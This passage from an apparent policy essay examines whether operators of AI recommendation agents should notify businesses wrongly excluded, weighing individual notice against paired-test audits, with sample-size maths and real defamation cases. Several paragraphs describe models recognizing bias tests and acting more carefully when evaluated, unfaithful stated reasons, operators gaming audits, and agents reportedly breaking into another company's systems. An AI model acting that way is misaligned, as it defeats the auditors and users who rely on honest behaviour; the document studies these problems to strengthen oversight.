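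Citron thinks hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right, so a hearing may not help much. She wants to preserve the aims of notice and hearings but doubts that the traditional procedures can achieve them alone. She proposes adding an inquisitorial form of quality control, in which someone looks for errors without relying on the injured person to prove them.

US law requires a hearing only for some decisions. In 1908, the Supreme Court held that property owners in Denver had a right to be heard about a special tax based on their particular situations. In 1915, it found no such right for a tax that applied generally. By analogy, an operator would owe Marino's a hearing about a finding that the restaurant discriminates, but not about a general preference for restaurants with online menus.

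Citron argues that software blurs this distinction. In one of her examples, a woman in Colorado loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets, but the benefits system doesn't classify her as homeless. She can't tell whether the system has incorrect information about her stay or is applying the wrong rule. Marino's could face the same uncertainty, since the agent may have confused it with another restaurant or may treat all old allegations as disqualifying.

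The argument is somewhat weaker when a private company makes the decision. As The Living Library explains, government owes people due process when it makes important decisions about their lives, liberty or property. An operator is not the government, and US courts may even protect its choices as speech. Marino's is also not entitled to customers in the way that a person who qualifies for health coverage is legally entitled to it, and it can still serve people who find it some other way, unless most agents avoid it. Except where a law requires platforms to notify businesses, the operator's duty would have to be moral.

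But the reasons for a hearing also apply to private agents. A private agent can confuse two names, staff may trust it too much, and the business it harms may be best placed to explain the mistake.

US courts decide how much procedure someone is due by weighing a safeguard's benefits against its cost, a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Citron argues that this test works badly for automated systems, because working out how a system reached a decision costs a lot, while the benefit builds up over many corrected decisions. Her point about costs applies to operators as well.

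Suppose an operator would have to spend $2,000 to find out why its agent rejects Marino's, and each lost table costs the family $60 in profit. The investigation would cost far more than one lost table, but less than 34. If 100 restaurants each lose one table a month to the same fault, they lose $6,000 in the first month. But the restaurants bear those losses, so the operator has little reason to count them unless someone makes it.

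### A notice to Marino's

To send a notice, the operator needs a record of why its agent leaves Marino's out. If the reason is the newspaper report, the operator could write to the contact address on the family restaurant's listing. It would tell the family that the agent has been leaving the restaurant out, link to the report and explain how to object, without identifying any customer. If the operator said only that the restaurant had failed to meet quality standards, the family would not know there was a report to answer.

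The family replies with their registration and lease, and points out that the report describes a restaurant in another city. Someone at the operator should compare the documents with the report, since the model that made the mistake might make it again. That person also needs the authority to overrule the agent.

The correction then has to identify the restaurant by more than its name. Citron describes an Army major who shared his name with a man convicted of plotting to bomb a temple. Officials pulled the major aside and interrogated him more than 15 times, even though he repeatedly applied for redress. If the operator only marked "Marino's" as cleared, it might also clear the restaurant that did discriminate. The operator should record the two addresses as separate businesses, then repeat the original request to see whether the family restaurant appears in the results. If the model still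 avoids the name because of something it learned in training, the operator could supply the correction whenever the restaurant comes up in a search, though it would have to test whether that worked.

If the agent excluded the restaurant because a user told it to avoid businesses that discriminate, the operator can make this correction without overruling the user. The agent still follows the user's instruction, but no longer wrongly applies it to this restaurant.

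The family may also never reply, because a message from an AI company about a scandal in another city could easily look like a scam. The operator should not treat silence as an admission of guilt. Citron cites a report that more than 70% of paternity findings in Los Angeles County were by default, and that more than 20% of those defaults involved innocent people. The operator should therefore check the address itself before it sends anything.

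The other Marino's would receive a similar notice, but its owner would have a harder case to answer. The owner might show that the restaurant has new management or has compensated the customers it turned away. The operator would need to say beforehand what would be enough to end the exclusion, or it could keep asking for more. If the owner denies the report, the operator may be unable to find out who is right, which a dishonest owner could exploit. One option would be to stop excluding the restaurant and show users the report beside the owner's reply, so a family that didn't want to take the risk could still eat somewhere else.

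## The view that independent audits should replace individual notice

An operator can notify Marino's only if it knows that its agent has excluded the restaurant. Suppose the agent would name Marino's in 30 of every 100 relevant conversations without the old newspaper report, but names it in only 25 with it. The report then accounts for about five of the 75 conversations that leave Marino's out, and nobody can tell which five. The operator has no record of a decision to exclude Marino's, because the exclusion is a statistical tendency, visible only by comparing many answers given with and without the report.

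For this reason, some people would rather have independent auditors test agents in bulk than have operators notify individual businesses. An operator could log each conversation in which the report appeared in the agent's search results, but the log would show only that the agent had the report. The agent might have left Marino's out even without it.

Asking the agent for its reasons may not help either. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. They wrote pairs of applications that differed in one factor and counted how often the decision flipped. When Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loan applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. In one pair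 with identical finances, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem for one applicant and acceptable for the other. If an operator based its notice on an explanation like that, the owner might spend weeks addressing a problem that hadn't caused the decision.

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) had models choose between fictitious doctors. The doctors' names affected the choice, though the models almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity. Gillani and Baig conclude that regulators should rely on recurring tests of behaviour instead of requiring explanations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent audits of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. ACES, a simulated shop from 2025, also tests agents by what they choose. These works deal with related problems, and concluding from them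 that a business needs no notice of its own exclusion is an extrapolation.

### A paired test for accusations of discrimination

In a paired test, an auditor gives an agent two cases that differ in only one feature and compares the answers. To test how accusations of discrimination affect the answers, the auditor could start by inventing 50 restaurants, each with a cuisine, price range, star rating and number of reviews, and writing two versions of each. One version would include a short news extract in which customers say staff turned them away because of their race, and the other would include an extract of the same length about a new menu.

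The menu story illustrates that extra text can affect a choice regardless of its content. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), GPT-4o chose between two matched products at the same price and almost always picked the one whose description had an extra neutral sentence.

The auditor then gives the agent a list of ten restaurants and asks it to recommend three for Saturday. One of the ten is a test restaurant, shown in one of its two versions. If the agent picked at random, it would choose that restaurant 30% of the time.

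An auditor should never put the two versions in the same list, because the agent might recognize the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models sets of applications that were identical except for the applicants' names or a trivial detail such as a hobby. The models could declare ties, and did so every time. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, the models volunteered that description only 2% of the time. An accusation is a better reason to choose between restaurants than a hobby is to choose between applicants, so agents might not declare ties in this test, but they might still behave more carefully than they would with a customer.

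Next, the auditor varies the accusation. It could rest on one customer's complaint, several complaints or an admission by the restaurant. It could come from a review site, a newspaper or a government website, and it could be one month, three years or fifteen years old. The auditor should assign the 27 possible combinations at random. The results would show, for example, whether the agent treats an old complaint on a review site as seriously as a recent admission.

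The auditor should also include a version in which the report is about a restaurant with the same name at a different address. If the agent still avoids the test restaurant, it is making the mistake that hurts Marino's.

The auditor then varies the owner's name and the restaurant's address, with and without the accusation. This shows whether the agent treats some owners or neighbourhoods worse in general, and whether it more readily acts on an accusation against them. The auditor should use several names for each group, since a single name may have associations unrelated to the group.

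The auditor also has to randomize the order of the list. Gillani and Baig found that models chose a doctor listed fifth 6.2 percentage points less often than the same doctor listed first. One model in Buecheler and colleagues' study picked the first of two products in about 97% of trials. If each product comes first half the time, such a model chooses each about half the time and looks impartial, so the auditor should also report the results for each position.

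The auditor should start a new conversation for each request and repeat the test with other kinds of request, such as asking the agent to rate one restaurant or decide whether to book it. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several formats because a model that passes in one may fail in another. They also recommend planting a disparity of known size to check that the analysis can find it. When they planted a difference of 0.50 standard deviations in their medical triage rankings, their analysis measured it as 0.48.

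Finally, the auditor counts how often the agent chose each version. If the agent never picks an accused restaurant, these counts can't distinguish a weak accusation from a strong one. Buecheler and colleagues solved the reverse problem, in which a model almost always chose a product with an attractive claim, by raising the product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the model nearly always chose the product whether it was described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers or with the neutral sentence. But the best-seller claim offset a price about 13% higher, while the neutral sentence offset only about 2%. An auditor could lower the accused restaurant's prices and record the discount at which the agent chooses it as often as it did before the accusation.

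### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the agent chooses a restaurant 30% of the time without the accusation and 25% of the time with it. Auditors usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The standard formula for the number of answers per version is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

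The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle term measures how much the two counts vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference the auditor wants to detect. The whole test therefore takes about 2,500 answers, which would cost roughly $200 at the price per answer that Ibrahim and Zaki paid for search-grounded ones.

The number of answers needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If the accusation halved the restaurant's chances, from 30% to 15%, about 120 answers per version would be enough. To detect a fall from 30% to 29%, the auditor would need about 33,000 per version. An audit that finds no effect should therefore state the smallest effect it could have detected. Otherwise, an operator could pass by paying for an audit too small to detect the effect.

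The auditor can spread 3,750 answers evenly across the 27 kinds of accusation instead of collecting 1,250 for each. Each age, source and level of strength would then appear in 1,250 answers, which is enough to compare averages, such as those for old and new reports. The auditor would need more answers to find out whether an accusation does more damage to owners with certain names. If the drop is five points for one group and ten for another, detecting the difference would take nearly 10,000 answers.

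The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If an auditor asked about a single restaurant 1,250 times, they would learn how the agent treats that restaurant but little about how it treats others. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials but used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, and they warn that this limits how far their results apply to other products.

Suppose the auditor used different restaurants for the two versions and collected 25 answers about each restaurant. If answers about the same restaurant had a correlation of 0.05, the auditor would need 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many answers, or 2,750 per version. Using every restaurant in both versions reduces this problem, because a restaurant that agents generally like then raises both counts.

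### False alarms

An auditor could also test real businesses individually, comparing the agent's answers with and without the damaging information about each. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 innocent businesses and the agent excludes none of them. At the 5% level, about 50 would still show a statistically significant difference in one direction or the other by chance.

Now suppose the agent does exclude 40 of the 1,000 businesses. A test with 80% power would find about 32 of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 48 of the other 960. Most of the businesses on the auditor's list would not have been excluded.

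The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The auditor would then flag a business only if its p-value was below 0.00005. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed arising by chance if the agent treated both versions alike. The correction keeps the risk of any false alarm across all 1,000 businesses to at most 5%. But to keep the same chance of detecting a real difference, the auditor would need about 3,800 answers per version instead of 1,250.

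The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. The auditor ranks the businesses from smallest p-value to largest and compares each p-value with a threshold. The threshold is 0.00005 for the first business and rises by 0.00005 with each rank, so it is 0.0015 for the thirtieth. The auditor finds the last business whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then reports it and every business ranked before it. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the reported businesses will be false alarms.

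Vohra and Ravikiran's study shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can matter. They planned 36 comparisons of how models treated applicants from different groups. In one, models rated job applicants with names associated with Black Americans 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. That difference would have been statistically significant on its own, but none of the 36 differences was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

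An auditor can also retest only the businesses that the first round flagged, using new answers. Of 50 false alarms, two or three would probably remain. Retesting removes most errors due to chance, but a flawed test will give the same wrong result twice. Vohra and Ravikiran found such a flaw in one of their own checks, where rewording the instructions seemed to change how models treated Black applicants. The apparent gap of 0.32 points shrank to 0.01 once they accounted for the two groups having been attached to different applications.

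### Differences between the agent tested and the agent customers use

Many auditors use an API, which lets a program send requests directly to a model. Customers use a chat product, where the operator may add hidden instructions, memory and its own search settings. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to seven AI systems through both the API and the chat product. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% correct against 91.5%) but lower in the chat product (90.8% against 93.9%). The test had only 200 questions, but an auditor who used the API alone could have ranked the two products in the wrong order.

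Wang and colleagues tried to close such gaps by giving the API models publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions. The average gap barely changed, falling from 6.5 percentage points to 6.4. Wang and colleagues point to the layers between the user and the model that auditors tend to overlook, which Neumann and Singh called the "missing middle" in 2025.

Search can add to the difference. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked GPT-5.4 fifty health questions with web search on. When they asked the same question twice through ChatGPT, or twice through the API, the two answers shared about 17% to 18% of their cited web pages. When they asked once through each, the overlap was 10.9%. An auditor using the API might therefore miss the old report about the other Marino's, even if customers' agents often find it.

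Testing the chat product directly avoids this problem but takes longer. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services. At that rate, 2,500 answers would take about 50 hours. They also warn that an operator's terms of service may forbid outsiders from automating their use of the product.

Even then, the auditor's account differs from a customer's. Pu and colleagues switched off memory and connected no personal data, and they expect such features to widen the gap. They cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted health advice to a user's religion and failed to recommend urgent care for a blood clot in the lung. An auditor could set up an account with a long history of conversations about civil rights and check whether Marino's disappears from its recommendations. But no set of test accounts could cover every real user's history.

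Audit results also go out of date. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, note that many updates are unannounced, so a model can change while its name stays the same. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's with GPT-5.3 but harder to read with GPT-5.4. Gillani and Baig would repeat the same test for every new release, which makes results comparable over time. But if all the questions are public, an operator could train its model to pass, so the auditor should keep some of them secret.

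Invented restaurants also have no history on the web, so a search-grounded agent that looked one up would find nothing and might drop it for that reason. The auditor can put all the information in the request, but this tests only how the agent chooses from a list, and agents omit most restaurants before that stage. As Ibrahim and Zaki point out, invented profiles can isolate what causes a choice but can't show whether real recommendations follow real quality.

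The auditor could test invented restaurants and accusations on a private copy of the agent, provided by the operator, that searches a closed set of pages. This would be safer than putting them on the public web, where they might mislead real customers or damage a real restaurant with the same name. The auditor could also hide the old report from this copy and see whether the real Marino's then appeared more often.

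### The restaurant that an audit misses

The most serious objection is that audits find general patterns, while the family's problem is a mistake about one restaurant. An auditor might report that an agent confuses restaurants with similar names once in a thousand cases, which could be a good result for the agent even if those mistakes ruin Marino's.

An auditor who tests real restaurants can still miss the affected ones unless the audit covers nearly every restaurant. If an agent has mistaken one restaurant in a thousand for a disgraced namesake, an auditor who picks 500 at random has about a 61% chance of missing all the affected ones.

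A supporter of audits could answer that a notice corrects only one mistake, and only if the owner replies. If the operator responds to an audit by making its agent compare addresses before connecting a report to a restaurant, every restaurant with this problem benefits, including those whose owners never suspected anything. Citron proposed this kind of quality control for government systems.

But the operator might not make the change, or the change might not help Marino's. The usual reply is that a business could request its own test. The family would give the auditor the restaurant's name, address and opening date. The auditor would then send the agent ordinary requests for a restaurant in their area, hiding the report in half of them, and compare how often Marino's came up with and without it. About 2,500 answers in total would probably be enough to detect a fall from 30% to 25%. If Marino's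 normally came up only 3% of the time, detecting a fall to 2.5% would take about 34,000.

The family would also first have to suspect the agent. Owners with an unexplained fall in trade might request tests just in case. With a thousand such requests, false alarms would again be a problem, and the auditor would have to retest before telling any owner that they had been excluded.

Auditors could instead look for likely victims. They could collect news reports of discrimination, list other restaurants with the same names as those in the reports, and test those first. This would probably find Marino's much sooner than random sampling. The auditor would then have to decide whether to tell the family. Telling them would be individual notice, though from the auditor rather than the operator.

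### Who could run the audits

Universities, regulators, consumer groups and trade associations could run such tests. A restaurant association has reason to look for wrongly accused members, but also to play down true accusations. Companies that sell AI-visibility services have the technical skills, but they profit when businesses worry about being left out.

Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for auditors of AI companies that would also suit this case. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between the industry and auditing would face a waiting period. Audited companies would also get a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. If an operator deserves that opportunity, it is hard to explain why an accused restaurant does not.

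Members of the public could help decide what to test. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and Licamele, 2026), participants prioritised decisions that affect many people, such as food choices, and those with high stakes, such as health. They were less reliable at judging the results, because they often assumed a disparity reflected a real trait of the group and asked whether it seemed plausible, in many cases relying on their own stereotypes. Customers on an audit panel who avoid a certain neighbourhood might likewise see no problem with an agent that avoids its restaurants.

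The access auditors need depends on what they are looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied how much each could see of the model under test. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups, asking more questions and using larger auditing networks usually helped much more than seeing the model's internal workings. This suggests that a paired test depends more on collecting many answers than on seeing inside the operator's model.

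The result was different when the developer could cheat by passing off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting this, however many questions they asked. They did better as they saw more of the model's internal calculations. The models in both experiments were small classifiers with five inputs, so the exact results may not apply to commercial agents. But an operator of a commercial agent could also cheat, by recognizing an auditor's account and giving it better answers than customers get. One protection would be for auditors to use ordinary-looking accounts that the operator can't identify.

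To audit an agent's accusations against businesses, auditors would need permission to automate the chat product and create accounts with different histories. They would also need to know when the operator changes the agent and which pages it retrieved for each answer, and be able to hide one page and repeat the request. Only the operator can provide most of this. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health AI to give researchers access to the product as customers experience it, and regulators could extend that requirement to agents that recommend businesses.

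Without such a rule, operators can set narrow terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

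## Whether a business could find out by itself

The family at Marino's could request an audit only if they already suspected an AI agent. If anything made them suspicious, it would probably be a fall in sales.

### Sales records

Suppose an agent starts excluding Marino's and the restaurant loses 4% of its sales. The family could compare average monthly sales before and after, but sales also rise and fall for other reasons. If σ is the standard deviation of monthly sales after adjusting for the season, an average over n months has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

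By the same 5% and 80% standards as the auditor's test, the loss, δ, has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the variation in the difference:

δ = 2.8σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of months they need on each side of the change:

n = 2(2.8σ/δ)²

If sales vary by 10% from month to month, n is 2 × (2.8 × 10 ÷ 4)² = 98. The family would need more than eight years of records from before the exclusion and another eight from after it. At a steadier restaurant, where sales vary by 5%, about 25 months on each side would be enough. Even then, the restaurant would have lost trade for two years before the family could reliably detect the loss. With only one year on each side, the family could reliably detect a loss only if it were at least about 11% when sales vary by 10%, or about 6% when they vary by 5%.

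The real loss could easily be smaller than 4%. In the earlier example, the agent named Marino's in 25 of every 100 conversations instead of 30, so the restaurant lost a sixth of its recommendations. That would cost it 4% of its sales only if agents' recommendations brought in 24% of those sales. If they brought in 6%, the loss would be 1%, and a restaurant whose sales vary by 10% would need 1,568 months on each side, or about 130 years.

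Using weekly figures wouldn't shorten the wait. The family would have about four times as many numbers, but each would vary about twice as much.

The formula also assumes that the months are independent, so a bad March doesn't make a bad April more likely. Real monthly sales are rarely independent, because roadworks or a new competitor can depress them for months. If each month's deviation had a correlation of 0.3 with the previous month's, the 98 months would increase to about 180.

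The family would also have to know when the exclusion began. If they tried 24 possible starting months and applied the Bonferroni correction, they would need about 190 months of data on each side instead of 98. That correction is too strict here because the 24 comparisons use mostly the same data, but they would still need some correction. There may be no clear starting month, since the loss would grow gradually as more customers started using AI agents.

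The family could shorten the wait by comparing its sales with those of a similar restaurant nearby, if that restaurant shared its figures. Bad weather would affect both, so the gap between their sales would change less. If the two restaurants' sales varied equally and had a correlation of 0.8, the wait would fall from 98 months to about 39.

The family could also look only at first-time guests, who are more likely than regulars to have asked an agent where to eat. Suppose these guests bring in a third of sales and the whole 4% loss comes from them. Their spending would drop by 12%. Even if it normally varied by 15% from month to month, about 25 months on each side would be enough to detect the drop.

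But a clear fall doesn't show what caused it, because a new restaurant across the street would also take mostly first-time guests. And some businesses have no fall to detect. If agents have left Marino's out since the day it opened, the family will think its sales are normal.

### Website visits

Website records could connect a change more directly to AI agents. When someone clicks a link, the browser usually sends the site the address of the site they came from (the referrer). Some AI services also add a label to their links. The family can use this information to count visits from ChatGPT or Perplexity and see which pages those visitors opened. If the site takes bookings, they can also see who booked. The records don't show what the visitor asked or what the agent wrote about the restaurant.

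A site's records don't show an agent's influence on many of the visits it prompts. A customer may read an agent's answer and then type "Marino's" into a search engine, so the site records a visit from the search engine. If the customer copies the web address into the browser, the site records no source for the visit. Some phone apps also open links without telling the site where the visitor came from. A click on a link in one of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, is normally recorded as an ordinary visit from Google. Customers who telephone, walk in or book through OpenTable may never visit the site.

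Some evidence suggests that these indirect routes matter. Pitenin cites research by Iannelli and Ai (2026), who linked people's browsing records to their conversations with AI assistants. When an assistant recommended a brand to people who hadn't previously engaged with that brand, searches for it rose by 4.3 percentage points and visits to its site by 2.4. A business that counted only labelled clicks would miss any of those visits that came through a search engine.

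Growth in the use of agents can also hide an exclusion. Suppose the restaurant's site gets 40 visits a month from AI agents, and those visits grow by 91% in a year, the increase Adobe found for US retail sites on Cyber Monday. Without an exclusion, Marino's would get about 76 visits a month. If an exclusion removed a sixth of those, it would get about 64. The family would see an increase of about 60% and might conclude that their new menu page was working.

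The site's server log can add a little evidence. Some agents open a restaurant's page while answering a question, and the log records the name of the program that fetched it. If an agent keeps fetching Marino's page but sends no visitors, it may be recommending other places. But its users may just be asking for the opening hours, which the agent can give them without sending them to the site. An agent may also rely on a directory or a saved copy of the page, which leaves no entry in the log.

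None of these records includes a customer who never came. If an agent sends a family elsewhere, that family doesn't open the restaurant's website, abandon a booking halfway or fill in a card asking how they heard about the place. The owner could pay for a survey of local residents, but they may not know either. Someone who received three good recommendations has no reason to think that the agent ruled out a fourth restaurant. The owner can count the customers an agent sent, but would need figures from the operator to know how many it steered away.

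### Asking the agents

The family could ask several AI agents for a good restaurant nearby. Pitenin's study of cafés, restaurants and bars in Bali gives an idea of what they would learn. Pitenin wrote six questions for each of eight kinds of customer, such as a couple on a date or parents with small children, in each of two districts, making 96 in all. Over seven days, Pitenin put each question to Perplexity ten times, to OpenAI's and Google's models five times each, and to Claude three times, which produced the 2,208 answers.

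A language model then extracted the venue names. Pitenin checked a sample using a second model and a human judge, and found that 97.6% of the extracted mentions were correct and that the first model had caught 99.1% of the mentions it should have. Software matched the names to the list of 4,776 venues.

The four systems made 9,791 recommendations but named only 689 venues, never recommending the other 85.6% on the list. Even among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, they never recommended 72.6%, so obscurity alone doesn't explain the omissions. No small group dominated among the venues they did recommend, and the one recommended most often received 1.9% of all recommendations.

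The 85.6% depends on how many questions Pitenin asked, and more questions would probably have found more venues and lowered the figure. But Google's listings miss many small food stalls, and Pitenin estimates that including such places would raise it to at least 92.6%. Pitenin asked the questions in English, about a tourist area, and through the models' APIs instead of the chat products. In a town with 40 restaurants, agents might eventually name most of them.

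The answers were also unstable. Pitenin measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of venues in both by the number in either. If two lists of five venues have two in common, they contain eight different venues, so the overlap is 0.25. When Pitenin asked the same system the same question again, the average overlap ranged from 0.22 for Claude, which Pitenin had limited to two searches per answer, to 0.45 for Gemini. Rewording the question without changing its meaning reduced the overlap further, from 0.40 to 0.19 for Perplexity.

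Pitenin repeated 16 of the questions two weeks later. The new answers differed from the old ones about as much as answers from the same week did from each other, so the variation seems to come mainly from chance rather than from changes in the systems' information. An owner who asks once and doesn't see the restaurant learns very little, but one who asks many times can estimate how often it appears in the answers.

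Suppose an agent names Marino's in 30% of relevant answers. If the family ask five times, there is about a 17% chance that the name never appears. If the agent names the restaurant in only 3% of answers, they could ask 100 times and still have about a 5% chance of not seeing it.

A family that recorded the agent's answers could detect a change sooner than one that relied on sales. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% takes about 1,250 answers before the change and 1,250 after it. At 100 answers a month, that is just over a year on each side, compared with 98 months of sales figures. But the family would have to start recording before they had any reason to worry, and an update to the agent could change its recommendations for reasons unrelated to any accusation.

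They would also have to recognize the restaurant's name reliably, which was difficult even in Pitenin's study. At first, venues listed on Foursquare, a public database of places, seemed to have 1.7 times the odds of being recommended. But the matching software had missed recommended venues more often when they weren't on Foursquare, and had wrongly counted the ones it missed as never recommended. After Pitenin corrected the matching, the odds ratio fell to 0.84, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The family could similarly miss a recommendation for "Marino's Trattoria", or count a recommendation for the other Marino's as their own.

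Another result came from an error in how Pitenin built the list. Venues with listed opening hours seemed to have about half the odds of being recommended. Pitenin had added 70 venues after the systems named them, but forgot to request their opening hours. Because the systems had named nearly all of these venues, their missing hours made listing hours look harmful. Pitenin reported the error and set the result aside.

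Norly, which funded the study, has a commercial interest in the results, so Pitenin froze the data before running the main analysis. The study also reported findings that don't help Norly, such as the lack of a Foursquare effect, but no independent group has repeated the census.

Pitenin also recorded whether a system recommended a venue, mentioned it neutrally or advised against it. But the answers couldn't show why a venue never came up.

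### How little silence proves

Suppose that agents exclude 1% of restaurants so completely that they never name them, and that they never name 85.6% of the rest anyway. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure. Among 10,000 restaurants, 100 would be excluded. Of the other 9,900, about 8,474 would also go unnamed. An owner who never sees their restaurant in the answers is therefore one of 8,574, of whom 100 are excluded:

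0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.856) ≈ 1.2%

If the owner put the chance of exclusion at 1% before asking the agents anything, 2,208 answers without the restaurant's name would raise it to about 1.2%. For a restaurant with at least 50 ratings, it would rise to about 1.4%, using Pitenin's figure of 72.6%. An owner who asked only ten questions would learn even less, because many more restaurants that aren't excluded would also be missing from ten answers.

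Going unnamed is stronger evidence of exclusion for a business that agents would be expected to name. If only 5% of comparable restaurants went unnamed, the same calculation would give about a 17% chance of exclusion. This might apply to the only Italian restaurant in a small town, or to one that an agent used to recommend every week. The owner would then have good reason to investigate, though exclusion would still not be the most likely explanation.

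Finding Marino's in the answers shows only that the agent doesn't exclude the restaurant every time. The agent could still be naming it in 25 of every 100 answers instead of 30.

### Asking about the accusation

The family could instead ask the agent whether Marino's has ever turned customers away because of their race. If the answer includes the newspaper story, they at least learn why the agent might steer customers away, and they can check whether the story is about another restaurant.

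A business can find an accusation by running its own searches if the AI system repeats the accusation fairly consistently. In a Munich case about AI Overviews, two searches in January and February 2026 returned fraud accusations similar to those in an earlier search, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The later of the two took place after the accused companies had sent Google a formal legal warning. The companies could therefore document the accusations by repeating the search.

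An agent that repeats an accusation when asked doesn't necessarily use it to choose restaurants. A question about racism prompts the agent to search for reports of racism, which it might never open when someone asks for a table on Saturday. The agent might also reply that it knows of no complaints, then find an old report when a customer asks it to avoid places that discriminate.

The family can't easily run a paired test of their own, because they can't hide the newspaper report from the agent. They could say in half their requests that the local Marino's has no connection with the one in the news, but mentioning the restaurant at all would probably make the agent more likely to recommend it.

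They could also put that explanation on their website and compare the agent's answers before and after. If Marino's came up more often afterwards, the report might have been keeping it out of some answers. But any new page might help a restaurant appear, so they would need to compare the explanation with an ordinary page of similar length. The explanation could also make things worse, because an agent that had never connected Marino's with the scandal might do so after reading a page that mentions both.

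### How researchers test for shadow-banning

Researchers have had more success at detecting shadow-bans from outside. One group examined more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles and found that, for almost one in 40, Twitter had hidden the account's replies or left its name out of searches. Such tests are possible because researchers know what the result should be. An account should appear when someone searches for its exact name, so its absence is suspicious.

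A request for a good restaurant has no such right answer. The closest test would be to ask an agent about Marino's by name, but an agent that never recommends the restaurant could still give its address and opening hours correctly, so the family would not learn about the exclusion.

Outside tests that detect an effect are also poor at finding its cause. In 2018, Vice News reported that several supporters of the US Republican Party no longer appeared in Twitter's drop-down search menu, and alleged that Twitter had shadow-banned them. Twitter denied it, and the same thing had apparently happened to some accounts that weren't political. When The Markup, a news organization, found that Meta had demoted posts with war-related images or pro-Palestinian hashtags, Meta blamed a bug.

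Better evidence came from inside Twitter in 2020, when hackers gained access to the company's moderation tools. Leaked screenshots showed that staff could see labels such as "Search Blacklisted" on accounts. An operator that kept a list of excluded businesses might have similar records. But if the exclusion were only a tendency of the model, a leak might not reveal any label for Marino's.

### How affected firms found out

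Some firms have discovered that they were losing customers because of a search engine or an AI system. They are not a representative sample, because a firm that never finds out can't complain or sue. But their cases show what kinds of clues have been enough for a firm to find out.

Soon after the British price-comparison site Foundem launched in 2006, it fell far down Google's search results, although it still ranked well on other search engines. The results were public, so its founders could type in the same searches as their customers and compare them. The fall was large enough to notice without statistics.

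Finding the reason for the drop and getting it reversed took much longer. Google restored Foundem's rankings only in late 2009. Foundem complained to the European Commission, which fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Foundem had an advantage over Marino's because a website's rank was a fairly stable number that anyone could check. If an agent recommended different restaurants each time, a similar comparison would require hundreds of answers.

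According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that allegedly made the false claim that he was a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac says he found out in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation showed him the claim and cancelled one of his concerts. It later apologized to him publicly. The courts have not tested his claims, and the summary no longer appears. If the First Nation had booked another musician without telling him why, he might have found no trace of the summary by the time he looked.

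Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels in Minnesota, learned more from its customers. Bensinger's *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* reports that the company's sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts late in 2024. When they asked why, former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a case with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, though Wolf River had never faced such a case.

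Wolf River Electric's own account gives a different order of events. The company says in the complaint attached to its *Summons* (2025) that it discovered the false claim around 2 September 2024, but it doesn't explain what led its employees to look. So it is unclear whether the cancellations revealed the false claim or helped the company understand a claim it had already found.

According to the complaint, Google's AI-generated text said that Wolf River was "currently facing a lawsuit" from the attorney general. Google cited four sources, but none reported such a lawsuit. One was a 2022 announcement by the attorney general that named ten parties, but not Wolf River. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed in the company's name, so customers who had never heard of a lawsuit might have searched for one.

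Wolf River Electric describes several customers who left in March 2025. One cancelled a $39,680 contract and mentioned lawsuits he had found on Google. Another turned down a $26,400 proposal. A third cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had assured them the claim was false. A non-profit withdrew from projects worth about $174,000, citing "several lawsuits in the last year". Another customer sent the sales staff a screenshot of the claim.

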